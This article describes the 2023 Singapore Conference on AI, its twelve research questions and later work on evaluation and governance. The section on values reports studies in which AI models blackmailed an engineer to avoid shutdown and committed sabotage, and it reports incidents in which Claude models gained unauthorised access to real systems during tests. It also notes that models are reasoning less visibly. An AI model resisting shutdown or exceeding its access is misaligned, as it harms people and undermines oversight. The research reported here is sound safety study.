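# The 2023 Singapore Conference on AI and its twelve questions

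## How the conference was organised and how the questions were written

The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) is a series of expert meetings on artificial intelligence that the government of Singapore convenes. The first, officially named the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good, ran from 4 to 6 December 2023. Forty-two invited experts spent the three days writing a 74-page report. It contains twelve questions about how people should develop, govern and use AI, known as the SCAI Questions, each with a short explanatory text. The experts did not try to answer the questions; the organisers hoped that researchers and governments would do so. A second meeting, in April 2025, drew on the questions and narrowed the subject to AI safety.

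The first meeting took place a year after ChatGPT's release and a month after the United Kingdom hosted an international AI Safety Summit. The G7 countries were working on common guidelines through the Hiroshima Process, and the United Nations had just set up an advisory body on AI.

### The convenors and their aims

Two Singapore government bodies, the Ministry of Communications and Information and the Smart Nation Group, organised the conference with the Topos Institute, an independent research organisation. The ministry, which became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in July 2024, oversees technology policy and the media. The Smart Nation Group, then part of the Prime Minister's Office, ran the digitalisation of public services. The Topos Institute's work is mostly technical and includes open-source software for scientific modelling. According to Topos Institute's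 *SCAI* (2024), the conference aimed to build an international community of people who would go on working together, and to have them identify the questions about AI that most needed answers.

Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, opened the conference by asking what another meeting on AI could add. Teo (2023), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, conceded that such conferences were already "a dime a dozen". She answered that the British summit, the G7 process and the UN body dealt with governing AI, preventing its risks or applying it to problems like climate change, while SCAI was meant to address the broader question of which obstacles prevented AI from being developed and deployed well.

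Teo wanted the conference to take good advice from abroad and to give something back, as Singapore had done before. The Dutch economist Albert Winsemius advised the country for almost 25 years from 1960 and recommended, against the conventional wisdom of the time, that it court foreign investors and build up manufacturing. Her example of giving back was water recycling. In the 1990s Singapore sent people to the United States to learn how to recycle water with membranes. Recycled water now meets up to 40% of the country's needs, and Singapore shares the know-how at a yearly international meeting.

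Singapore also had a plainer national interest, since AI could help its small workforce do more and no country could keep out the technology or its effects. Teo also spoke about the dangers in terms that ministers seldom used in 2023. She said AI agents acting on their own might work against human societies, and that there was "no reason why it cannot happen".

On the evening of the first day, Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, presented Singapore's second National AI Strategy at a conference dinner in the National Gallery. The government had consulted more than 300 experts and organisations on it, according to the diplomatic news site Indiplomacy (2023). The strategy covers training AI specialists, building up an AI industry and researching responsible and resource-efficient AI. The timing gave Singapore an international audience for its domestic plans, though the delegates had no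 part in the strategy.

### The delegates

The 42 delegates came from 16 countries. Seventeen are listed as professors in the official list, Singapore Conference on AI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts*, and most of those seventeen work in computer science or machine learning. The others include founders of AI companies, two venture capitalists, an independent analyst and heads of nonprofits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face each had at least one delegate.

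Michael Sellitto was head of geopolitics and security at Anthropic. Zhang Hongjiang chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main AI research institutes. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson is a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Iqbal Dhaliwal directs J-PAL, a centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that runs field trials of anti-poverty programmes. Two others represented opposite sides of a familiar debate about which dangers deserve attention. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had called that spring for a pause in training the largest models because of the risks to humanity. Rumman Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, tests AI systems for harms that people already suffer, such as bias.

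The organisers deliberately invited Chinese and Western experts together, at a time when such meetings were becoming harder to arrange. Researchers from Peking, Fudan and Tsinghua universities attended alongside researchers from MIT, Berkeley and Oxford. In other respects the group was narrower than the phrase "global good" suggests. None of the universities or large companies on the delegate list is in Africa or Latin America, and only one delegate, from the United Arab Emirates, is listed as a policymaker. One delegate, Ilyas Khan, also chaired the Topos Institute, so the organisers and authors were not entirely separate groups.

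The Singapore Conference on AI's longer official list, *Participants of SCAI 2023* (2023), originally had 58 entries because it included the conference's directors, facilitators and a handful of people labelled "sherpa". In diplomacy, a sherpa is the official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf. Two of the sherpas at SCAI were Bryan Low, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, and Sng Ren Yeong, a managing director at the state investment company Temasek. Their biographies on the conference's website, *Bryan LOW* (2023) and *SNG Ren Yeong* (2023), cover their careers but not what they did at the meeting, so it is only a guess that their job matched the diplomatic meaning.

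### From 170 questions to twelve

The programme had no speakers, panels or parallel tracks. Vaughn Tan, a strategy researcher at University College London, helped to design it. In *The hot-air balloon conference*, Tan (2023) compares an ordinary conference to a train, which runs on rails to a known station, and SCAI to a balloon, which drifts but which its crew can still steer. The organisers knew that they wanted good questions at the end, but not how many the delegates would propose, how these would group together or which would survive, so they could not plan the second day until they had seen the first. Tan describes three members of the programming team still arranging tables and time slots after three in the morning.

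The work began with a rough map of broad areas of concern about AI. Delegates then proposed 170 questions, about four each, to cover as much of the map as possible. They grouped similar questions and narrowed them down to twelve through discussion and a series of indicative votes, which show where a group leans without binding it.

By Tan's account, the delegates voted on clusters of proposals, so many of the 170 proposals could survive as parts of the twelve broader questions. Some of the final wording seems to come from such mergers. Question 9 covers both catastrophic risks and ongoing harms, and its wording refers to disagreement about how severe, likely and urgent these are. Question 7 combines two questions, where in the AI industry fairness is at stake and what to do about it.

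In the last phase the delegates wrote the texts. Everyone could see live versions of all the drafts, along with summaries of their progress and requests for help from groups that were stuck. According to Topos Institute, a "table 3" was still debating AI and safety hours after the day's writing had ended. Nearly 30 facilitators and note-takers supported the delegates, and Tan puts the logistics and liaison team at around 80 more, or well over two staff for every expert. The facilitators got their instructions at most an hour before each day began. On the third day the organisers released the questions at a press conference.

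### What made a question good enough

Tan believes a meeting of this kind needs a clear way to recognise good work, even though nobody can specify the work in advance. SCAI used two criteria for this.

A question is *foundational* if a good answer would help answer other important questions about AI. Tan compares this to a stack of stones in which some hold up others. A question is *tractable* if people can make progress on it and can tell when they have done so.

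The delegates chose the questions, but the designers set the first criterion, foundationality. Tan had named it as a key test of a good question in his newsletter, *The Uncertainty Mindset*, five days before the conference opened. During the drafting, the organisers asked the delegates to balance foundationality against tractability. The two tend to conflict, because the more a question bears on everything else, the more general it usually is, and the harder it is to say what would count as progress.

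Question 12, on methods for evaluating the safety of AI, does well on both criteria. Much else depends on these methods, since a regulator cannot enforce a safety requirement without a way to check whether a system meets it, and a hospital cannot choose sensibly between two systems if neither has been meaningfully tested. Progress can also be observed. The methods are improving if two laboratories independently test the same model and reach the same verdict, or if poor test results predict failures in use.

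The question "Which chatbot scored highest on Singapore's secondary-school physics examination in 2023?", invented here for contrast, is tractable but not foundational. A teacher with a marking scheme could settle it in an afternoon, but the answer would help with almost nothing else and would be out of date as soon as the next models came out.

Foundationality works better for ruling out questions like that one than for choosing among serious candidates. Better evaluation would help make AI systems reliable, which is the subject of Question 1, but a better understanding of reliability would also help people design evaluations, so the criterion can't settle which question is more foundational. This may be one reason why the process ended with votes.

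Each published text follows a template with three parts, and the template ties the criteria to the writing:

- *Context and assumptions.* The authors state what they take for granted, so that a reader who disagrees can see where the disagreement starts.
- *The question.* They word it precisely and explain why it is foundational, that is, which other questions a good answer would open up.
- *Indicators of progress.* They describe what would show that someone is answering the question. This part carries the argument that the question is tractable.

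The opening of the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI Question 11*, on the use of AI for social good, is an example of the first part. It starts from the premise that a business can judge AI by revenue and costs, while governments and charities have no thorough way to measure its real effect. Readers may well doubt that businesses find this so easy, and they can dispute the premise directly because it is stated.

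### Why questions came first, and what the method could not do

The organisers started with questions mainly so that delegates would settle what the important issues were before anyone promoted solutions. Topos Institute observes that people usually come to a meeting on AI with their minds made up. Some see mostly opportunity and others mostly risk, and those who worry about risk disagree over whether near-term or existential risk matters more. If such a group goes straight to solutions, each camp presents the remedy for its own problem. Tan adds that a good question can also coordinate people who never meet, since many groups can work on it in their own ways.

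Teo claimed more broadly that asking the right questions was how the world had practically eliminated smallpox, banned CFCs (the gases that damage the ozone layer) and developed COVID vaccines. The CFC example supports her, because it mattered that chemists thought to ask what the gases do in the upper atmosphere. Smallpox is a weaker example, since people had known for centuries what the problem was, and the hard part was vaccinating people in every country that still had the disease.

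People can also agree on a question while disagreeing about its answer. Someone who wants a binding treaty on AI and someone who wants no new laws can both endorse "What are optimal governance structures and regulatory measures for AI?" The indicators of progress therefore matter more than their place at the end of each text suggests, because defining success commits an author to something that another delegate might reject.

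Other limits come from the format. The organisers chose the 42 participants, and a different group might have produced different questions. With so many computer scientists and so few serving officials, one would expect more confidence about testing AI systems than about passing laws. The conference lasted only three days, and participants spent a good part of that time proposing and sorting questions before anyone could write a final text. The texts are also unsigned, so a reader cannot tell whether a given passage had the support of most participants or only a few. Contributors have occasionally come forward; Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, states in *Singapore Conference on AI* that he helped design and write Question 6, on the values that AI should follow. Anonymity probably had benefits too, because it let employees of rival companies, and researchers from China and the United States,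 write together without having to defend each sentence at home.

The organisers anticipated much of this criticism. In the foreword to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023), they call the texts a best effort and "certainly not final", invite others to build on them, and warn that they do not necessarily represent the views of any participant or of the organisers. The report's formal title begins with the words "Preliminary Conversations". These caveats are a fair reply to the complaint about haste, since later authors can improve a rough draft. They are a weaker reply to the complaint about who attended, because readers cannot know which questions an absent group would have raised. The organisers were less modest in the press release, MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), which presents the twelve questions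 as a "comprehensive set of challenges" that can steer research and policy for the world. Three days of work by 42 people could hardly support that claim, though it could support the careful first draft that the foreword describes.

### The report at the United Nations

Four people at the conference also belonged to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom the Secretary-General had asked to recommend how the world should govern AI. Three of them were delegates: Tallinn, Nelson and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The fourth, He Ruimin, was Singapore's chief AI officer and one of the conference's directors. They flew from Singapore to New York for the body's first in-person meeting later that week. Topos Institute, which co-organised the conference, reports that they used the SCAI report to inform the discussions there, but does not say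 which of its questions came up or whether they changed anyone's mind.

### The twelve questions

The questions below are shorter and plainer than the official wording, which is in the Singapore Conference on AI's *List of SCAI Questions*. The numbers are for reference and do not imply any ranking.

1. How can people make sure that AI systems are reliable and deserve trust?
2. How can organisations and countries collect good data for AI and share it with one another?
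3. Which institutions and rules would govern AI best?
4. How should researchers advance AI so that it solves scientific problems that matter to all of humanity?
5. What can designers of new kinds of AI learn from natural intelligence and the way it develops?
6. How can developers find out which values and norms AI should follow, and build them in?
7. Where in the AI industry do access, control and competition need to be fair, and what should be done about it?
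8. How can AI make education more effective, efficient and accessible around the world?
9. How can people reduce AI's catastrophic risks and its ongoing harms while they disagree about how serious, likely, urgent and reversible these are?
10. Which speed bumps and incentives would lead online channels to limit the damage from false or misleading information campaigns?
11. How can organisations that want to use AI for social good judge which systems work, and apply them?
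12. How can people establish sound methods for evaluating the safety of AI, and keep to them?

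## What the delegates asked about reliability, values, risk and evaluation

Questions 1, 6, 9 and 12 concern how AI systems behave and how people could find out. The four texts overlap, and in each the delegates call for better tests, but each focuses on a different failure: a system can fail to meet its specification, follow the wrong values, cause a catastrophe or slowly make people's lives worse.

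### Reliability and trustworthiness (Question 1)

In 2023 people were already using AI for high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, although language models often "hallucinated", or produced statements with no basis in reality. The delegates started from this premise in the text SCAI published for Question 1, and they distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse.

A system is *reliable* if its outputs consistently meet a well-defined set of requirements, even in new or changing conditions. *Trustworthiness* is broader and concerns the relation between the system and its users. It includes whether the system behaves as they expect, follows human norms of fairness and ethics, and holds up when someone tries to make it fail.

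Reliability is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. The delegates gave the example of a self-driving car. Engineers can set a standard for its speed and stability in different weather and traffic, and the car can meet it every time. Passengers may still not trust the car, because it drives unlike a human.

A car that drives unlike a human might be safer than one that drives like a human, and the example doesn't settle whether designers should then change the car or passengers should change their expectations. If expectations are part of the definition, advertising could make a car more "trustworthy" without any change to the car. The delegates partly guarded against this by requiring the specification itself to be correct and useful to the user. They also wanted users to be able to observe and interpret how a system reaches its decisions.

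Much of the text is about how to specify open-ended tasks. The delegates wanted tests that are standardised, reproducible and need few resources to run, but also as close as possible to the real task, with real users where appropriate. These aims conflict. A conversation with a worried patient is more realistic than a multiple-choice medical exam, but it is more expensive and harder to repeat, and a computer can't easily mark it because many different answers would be acceptable. The delegates also wanted tests to cover bias as well as average accuracy. They left open whether anyone could prove a system reliable, rather than only test it, when its inner workings are open to inspection.

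A system also has to stay reliable as the world changes. It needs to recognise questions unlike those in its training data, and its confidence should match its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Another open question was whether this requires an understanding of cause and effect.

The delegates named several signs of progress:

- Researchers would have standard benchmarks for open-ended tasks, and a process for continually making new ones, since developers tend to tune their systems to any fixed test.
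- Engineers would have a set of principles called "Design for Reliability", modelled on the practice of designing a product so that a factory can make it easily.
- Researchers would have methods for proving that a model's outputs are correct even when an adversary interferes.
- Organisations would be using AI in more fields, with more autonomy and for longer stretches.

Growing use is the easiest of these to observe, but it is weak evidence of reliability. A company may deploy an unreliable system because it is cheap or because a competitor already has. The delegates themselves assumed that people were using AI for serious decisions before it was reliable enough.

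Progress on observing how systems reach decisions has been mixed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to check. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which can leave people less to check. OpenAI reported a similar decline between two of its own models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is responding with tools to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

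### Whose values, and how to build them in (Question 6)

A system can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm if the specification reflects bad values. Researchers call the task of making AI follow chosen values *alignment*, and they have often described the target as "user intent" or "human values". In SCAI's published text for Question 6, the delegates objected to both phrases because users can have malicious intentions and humans can hold abhorrent values. They also thought alignment researchers had focused too narrowly on technical methods and drawn too little on the social sciences and humanities.

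The delegates treated the choice of values as an ordinary political problem, a collective decision on a matter of common concern. People first need material for the debate. Most societies already have views on discrimination and accountability that they can apply to AI. Other questions have no ready answers, such as whether the same moral reasons apply when a person delegates a task to an AI agent as when they delegate it to a human assistant, and whether extremely capable AI can be consistent with democratic government at all.

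The delegates then divided the decisions into three layers:

- *Global.* The whole world would agree on a few minimal norms, as it has on certain basic human rights. These would include which highly capable systems nobody should be able to produce.
- *National or regional.* States, or bodies such as the European Union, would set more substantive minimum standards, much as countries that accept the same human rights still differ over civil and political rights.
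- *Individual or company.* Within those limits, people and companies would choose how they want their systems to behave. The delegates compared this to virtue. Someone who merely obeys the law and violates nobody's human rights is not yet a good person, and a company that builds autonomous systems should likewise aim higher than the minimum.

As an invented example, the world might agree that no AI may help build a biological weapon, a country might require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and a company might decide how bluntly its chatbot criticises a user's business plan.

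The scheme works best when people agree on which layer a norm belongs to. Often they won't, because what one government considers a minimum standard for political speech, another considers censorship. Companies also tend to sell one model in many countries, so their choices can spread much further than the third layer implies. The delegates conceded that existing means of making collective decisions are "often compromised". They thought AI might help, for example by supporting public deliberation, but warned against using technology to replace politics.

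#### The argument about human feedback

Once people have chosen the values, developers have to build them in. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. The delegates considered this a significant achievement but did not expect it to work well for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions. Their argument runs as follows:

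1. With a chatbot, people judge written answers, and training changes written answers. The behaviour that people evaluate is the same as the behaviour that training shapes.
2. In an agent, a language model is the control centre of a larger system.
3. The behaviour that matters in an agent is what it does in the world, which is more than the completion of a prompt.
4. Feedback on answers therefore no longer covers the behaviour that matters, and developers should not expect it to shape that behaviour well.
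5. The cost of failure is also likely to be higher, because the system acts.

The argument is weak at its fourth step, because people could judge an agent's actions instead of its answers, and the first three premises don't rule that out. The argument shows only that training on conversations may not carry over to actions, not that human feedback will fail. The delegates could have made a stronger argument from a problem they listed elsewhere in the text, the difficulty of supervising systems much more capable than humans, since a person who can't follow what an agent did can't rate it properly.

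Anthropic has since encountered the narrower problem. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour of the Claude 4 models largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the relevant data was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but was not enough for agents.

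Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, and the researchers think this was because that model was poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations. This is good evidence for the delegates' view, since a model trained on feedback about chat was a poor guide to how an AI should act.

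Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But the most efficient remedy poses a problem for the delegates' argument. It used only conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model took no actions in this data, yet training on it worked as well as the larger set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have, the rate was 19%. Training on conversations can evidently improve how a model acts if the conversations teach the right thing.

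The delegates' suggestions for other methods have fared better than their explanation of why RLHF would fail. They proposed building values in during pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, written to resemble pre-training text. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning. The delegates also hoped to use language models' competence with moral concepts, and the success of the advice data suggests that this was sensible.

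These results come from one company's models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its reward. Later evidence is less encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had switched off safeguards for the tests, and an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed its own operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. So the delegates were right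 to doubt that good behaviour in one setting would carry over to another, and that doubt now applies well beyond RLHF.

Besides AI training, the delegates proposed *sociotechnical* methods, which consider the AI together with the people and institutions around it. One such method is teaching users not to defer to a machine automatically. The delegates also wanted testers to go beyond eliciting rude text from a chatbot and to build simulations in which many agents interact.

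The seven indicators of progress include serious political debate, more public participation in how companies design AI, and compelling answers to the new moral questions. Most are hard to check, because people will disagree about, for example, which answers are compelling. The last indicator is much more definite, requiring robust criteria for deciding when the attempt to build in values has failed and a system is too unsafe to release.

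### Catastrophic risks and ongoing harms (Question 9)

Question 9 concerns what to do while experts disagree about the severity, probability, timing and recoverability of AI catastrophes. The delegates did not try to settle these disputes in the text SCAI published for the question. They assumed that catastrophe does not require artificial general intelligence, since narrower systems could already cause society-wide harm, and that it need not involve bad intentions. Harm can come from accidents, wilful indifference, or a whole system in which no single party is responsible. Their example of the last was widespread, irreversible addiction to a technology.

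The delegates also estimated when particular risks might arise. According to The Straits Times' *Global players list 12 most urgent concerns that AI poses to mankind* (2023), they thought widespread social harm and AI-assisted cybercrime were already happening, and considered an economic collapse caused by AI plausible in the near future.

The delegates asked the same questions about each catastrophic risk. What are the warning signs, if any, and who should watch for them? How soon might the harm come? Who decides whether the risk is worth taking, and how? If prevention fails, how can people limit the damage and recover, and at what cost?

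#### Why fix the warning signs in advance

The delegates proposed agreeing on warning signs and thresholds before they are needed. Their list includes computing power, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, job losses, lawsuits, expert testimony, and the spread of fake content, impersonation and cyberattacks. They explained why with the story of the frog in slowly heating water, which never notices the moment to jump out. If each month is only slightly worse than the last, no month seems to call for drastic action unless people have already written down the point at which they will act.

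Fixing thresholds early also avoids some of the disagreement. Someone who thinks AI is decades away from designing a dangerous virus gives up little by accepting strict rules that apply only after a model has shown that ability. It doesn't resolve disputes about severity, because someone who considers a harm minor will not accept an expensive response even when the warning sign appears. Lawsuits and job losses are late signs, because the harm has usually begun by the time they appear. The delegates gave no numbers, so it is unclear how many lost jobs should trigger a response, or what the response should be.

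Their other indicators were stress tests for critical systems before full deployment, independent audits, oversight that includes representatives of likely victims, and perhaps international oversight of the most powerful systems. They admitted that people might not agree on what a catastrophe is, and that preparing for many kinds would take more staff and money than preparing for one.

#### What 272 experts estimated

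A later survey measured this disagreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

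The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would add no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The highest level of harm, catastrophic, meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

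Without further measures, the average estimate for a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. Five of the risks with high estimates were these:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
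| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The table's 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities is the estimated chance of a catastrophe, meaning either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. The percentages can't be added together because the risks overlap. The panel may also have been more worried than most experts, because some members nominated themselves and people rated risks in their own specialities. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much stricter definition that in one case required 800 million deaths.

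For Question 9, the experts' disagreements matter more than their average ratings. Their overall severity scores clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but the experts differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic level was. When they had to pick their three greatest concerns, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8% of them. They still disagreed after three rounds of exchanging reasons, which supports the delegates' decision to plan for disagreement instead of waiting for it to end.

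The survey covers only part of what the delegates asked. The researchers asked the experts about severity and probability over a fixed period of five years, but did not ask separately whether the world could recover, or ask them to choose warning signs. They noted that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is the kind of threshold the delegates wanted, but the researchers used 10% only as a point of comparison.

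The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, supports international oversight because a country that restricts dangerous capabilities may still be at risk if others do not.

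### Measuring harm before and after deployment (Question 12)

The tests in Question 1 are mainly meant to show whether a system meets its specification and suits its users. Question 12 is about whether people end up worse off once the system is in use. A companion chatbot could answer every question accurately and please its users while they gradually lose touch with their friends. Delegates had slow harms like this in mind, and the text SCAI published for Question 12 mentions growing loneliness and the loss of human autonomy.

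The delegates defined safety as working as expected and avoiding unacceptable outcomes, including psychological and social harm and damage to security, the economy or democracy. They assumed that the world largely agreed on high-level principles for safe AI but lacked the techniques to apply them. Developers in 2023 relied on simple measures, such as how diverse their datasets were, which could not show whether a product had increased any harm.

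#### A baseline for harm

The delegates proposed measuring conditions before a system is deployed, stating the intended outcome, and measuring again afterwards. Suppose 20% of a city's teenagers report being lonely before a companion chatbot arrives, and 24% do a year later. The chatbot could have caused the four-point rise, but not the original 20%.

The chatbot may not be responsible for the four-point rise in loneliness either, since something else could have changed that year. If loneliness also rose by three points in a similar city without the chatbot, only one point is left to explain. The delegates saw this problem and asked which statistics on deployment, use and later modifications would be needed to link a design choice to a social outcome. They suggested the World Values Survey, which collects people's beliefs and attitudes in many countries, as one source for a baseline. They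 also wanted costs and benefits broken down by group so that an average could not hide harm to a minority.

The method requires a first measurement before people start using the system, and there may be no time to take one if a product spreads in weeks. Once almost everyone uses such products, there is also no similar city left for comparison.

#### Who is responsible for what

The delegates divided duties between *developers*, who make AI components, and *deployers*, whose products reach the public. A deployer must obtain adequately tested components and keep a clear channel for reporting users' problems to the developer, who must redesign the system in response. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant would have to check that its supplier had tested the underlying model, and the supplier would have to fix faults that the hospital's doctors found.

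This arrangement depends on the deployer having some influence, and a small clinic can hardly make a large AI company redesign a model. The delegates also left open who decides how much testing is adequate for a hospital as opposed to a bank. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed more of the burden on general-purpose developers, since an early decision about a model affects everything built on it.

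The delegates suggested an AI version of a computer emergency response team, or CERT, to handle problems that appear after release. In cybersecurity, these teams collect reports of vulnerabilities and help organisations deal with them. The AI version would collect and analyse reports of failures and work with developers and deployers on improvements. It could notice, for example, that complaints about ten products all trace back to one model, which no single deployer could see. The delegates also considered paying people to report safety problems, and wanted ordinary users to be able to report problems and get a response.

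#### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

The indicators for Question 12 include public confidence in AI, openness about what counts as an unacceptable outcome, and regular, reliable reports of harm. Confidence is a doubtful measure, because people can be confident in a dangerous product. A better measure is the appearance of new standards, reusable tests or procedures for building tests, with a focus on reliability and impact.

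Government institutes have made progress on evaluation procedures. In November 2024, ten members, including Singapore, the United States, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. The network later changed its name and concentrated on the science of evaluation, and it met in San Diego in 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists eight points of agreement. For instance, evaluators should state in advance what they are testing for, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

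The members had not agreed on how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models. This matters for Question 12 because people are affected by a finished product and how they use it, and a model is only one component. The members also disagreed on how flexible report templates should be, and left open whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. None of the eight points involves measuring a population before and after a product's release. On this evidence, the indicator is partly met for reliability and hardly met for impact. UK AISI, which took on coordinating the network for 2026, planned to turn the shared principles into more detailed guidance later that year.

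## What the delegates asked about governance, access and public benefit

Question 3 is about who should have the authority to require safety tests and act on the results, and what rules they should make. Questions 2 and 7 are about access to the computing power, models and data used to build AI. The remaining five are about scientific research, designs based on the brain, education, misinformation and social programmes.

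### Governance and regulation (Question 3)

In the text SCAI published for Question 3, the delegates assumed that progress in AI that people can trust requires effective, efficient and legitimate governance, and that such governance doesn't obstruct innovation. They didn't argue for this, though many companies would dispute it. They focused on how rules from different bodies could fit together, and listed six dimensions along which governments have to choose.

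Suppose a company sells a program that checks chest X-rays for lung cancer, and hospitals in Singapore and Germany want to buy it. The company is invented, but the rules below are real.

- *Legitimacy.* Who has the right to make the rules? In Singapore the Health Sciences Authority (HSA) regulates medical devices, while in Germany much of the relevant law comes from the European Union. Radiologists' associations could write standards too, but patients don't elect them.
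- *Sectors.* Should one law cover all AI, or should each field have its own? Singapore would regulate the program mainly as a medical device. In Germany it would come under medical-device law and also under the EU's AI Act, a general law that, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk.
- *Types of tool.* Governments can choose among legislation, mandatory codes, voluntary frameworks, standards and conditions on public purchasing. Singapore combines compulsory registration of devices with practical guidelines on AI in healthcare, which it updated in March 2026.
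- *Points of intervention.* Regulators can check a product before sale or act afterwards. According to the Health Sciences Authority's *Medical Devices Industry Briefing* (2026), manufacturers must submit details of the training data and evidence of performance before sale. They can then make software changes that the HSA has approved in advance, and the HSA monitors the product instead of reviewing every update.
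- *Levels of government.* Rules can be municipal, national, regional or global. Singapore and Malaysia now rely on each other's assessments of many medical devices, so a product registered in one country can get a shorter review in the other. The company would still have to satisfy EU law separately.
- *Accountability.* If the program misses a tumour, the company, the hospital or the doctor who trusted it might be responsible. Governments also have to choose the penalty, which could be a fine, a ban or a criminal sanction. Singapore's guidelines, as Singapore's Ministry of Health describes them, set out separate responsibilities for developers, healthcare organisations and professionals.

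A government can't make these choices one at a time. If it lets a manufacturer update software without a new review, it needs good monitoring after sale, which depends on hospitals reporting missed tumours.

The rules may also depend on who wrote the software. *HSA introduces exemption from manufacturer's licensing and product registration requirements* (2026), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, describes an exemption that took effect in Singapore in February 2026. Selected public healthcare bodies no longer need a manufacturer's licence or product registration for AI software they develop for public healthcare, though safeguards apply. If one of these bodies wrote the same X-ray program, it could skip steps that the company had to complete. This may be justified, since a public hospital isn't trying to sell the program, but the company could fairly ask whether its own version is any less safe for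 patients.

#### Whether any arrangement can be "optimal"

Governance can be called optimal only for a stated goal, and the delegates wanted it to be effective, efficient and legitimate all at once. For example, a long review of the X-ray program might prevent 10 deaths from missed tumours but lead to 30 others by keeping a useful tool out of hospitals. A short review would be better if only lives counted, but the public might refuse to accept deaths caused by a machine that the government had approved in a hurry, and there is no agreed way to weigh legitimacy against lives.

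The word still has a weaker meaning, which rules out any arrangement that is worse than an available alternative in at least one respect and better in none. If two laws make the company run the same safety test twice, it pays more and nobody is safer. Governments can remove rules like that without agreeing on how to weigh their aims. Each remaining arrangement has some advantage over the others, and choosing among them is a political decision.

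The delegates asked for an "appropriate combination" of measures and accepted that some differences between countries are unavoidable because political values differ. On that reading, Singapore and Germany could treat the X-ray program differently and both be right, so the word "optimal" in the title question is misleading.

#### Europe's postponed rules

The delegates' seven measures of progress include more countries taking clear positions on AI regulation, departments working together, and international standards that let different countries' rules work side by side. They also wanted more information about how companies develop their models.

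The EU's AI Act has banned eight practices, including social scoring, since February 2025. Its heavier duties, for "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications, were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The original date for products was August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so the X-ray company would gain a year.

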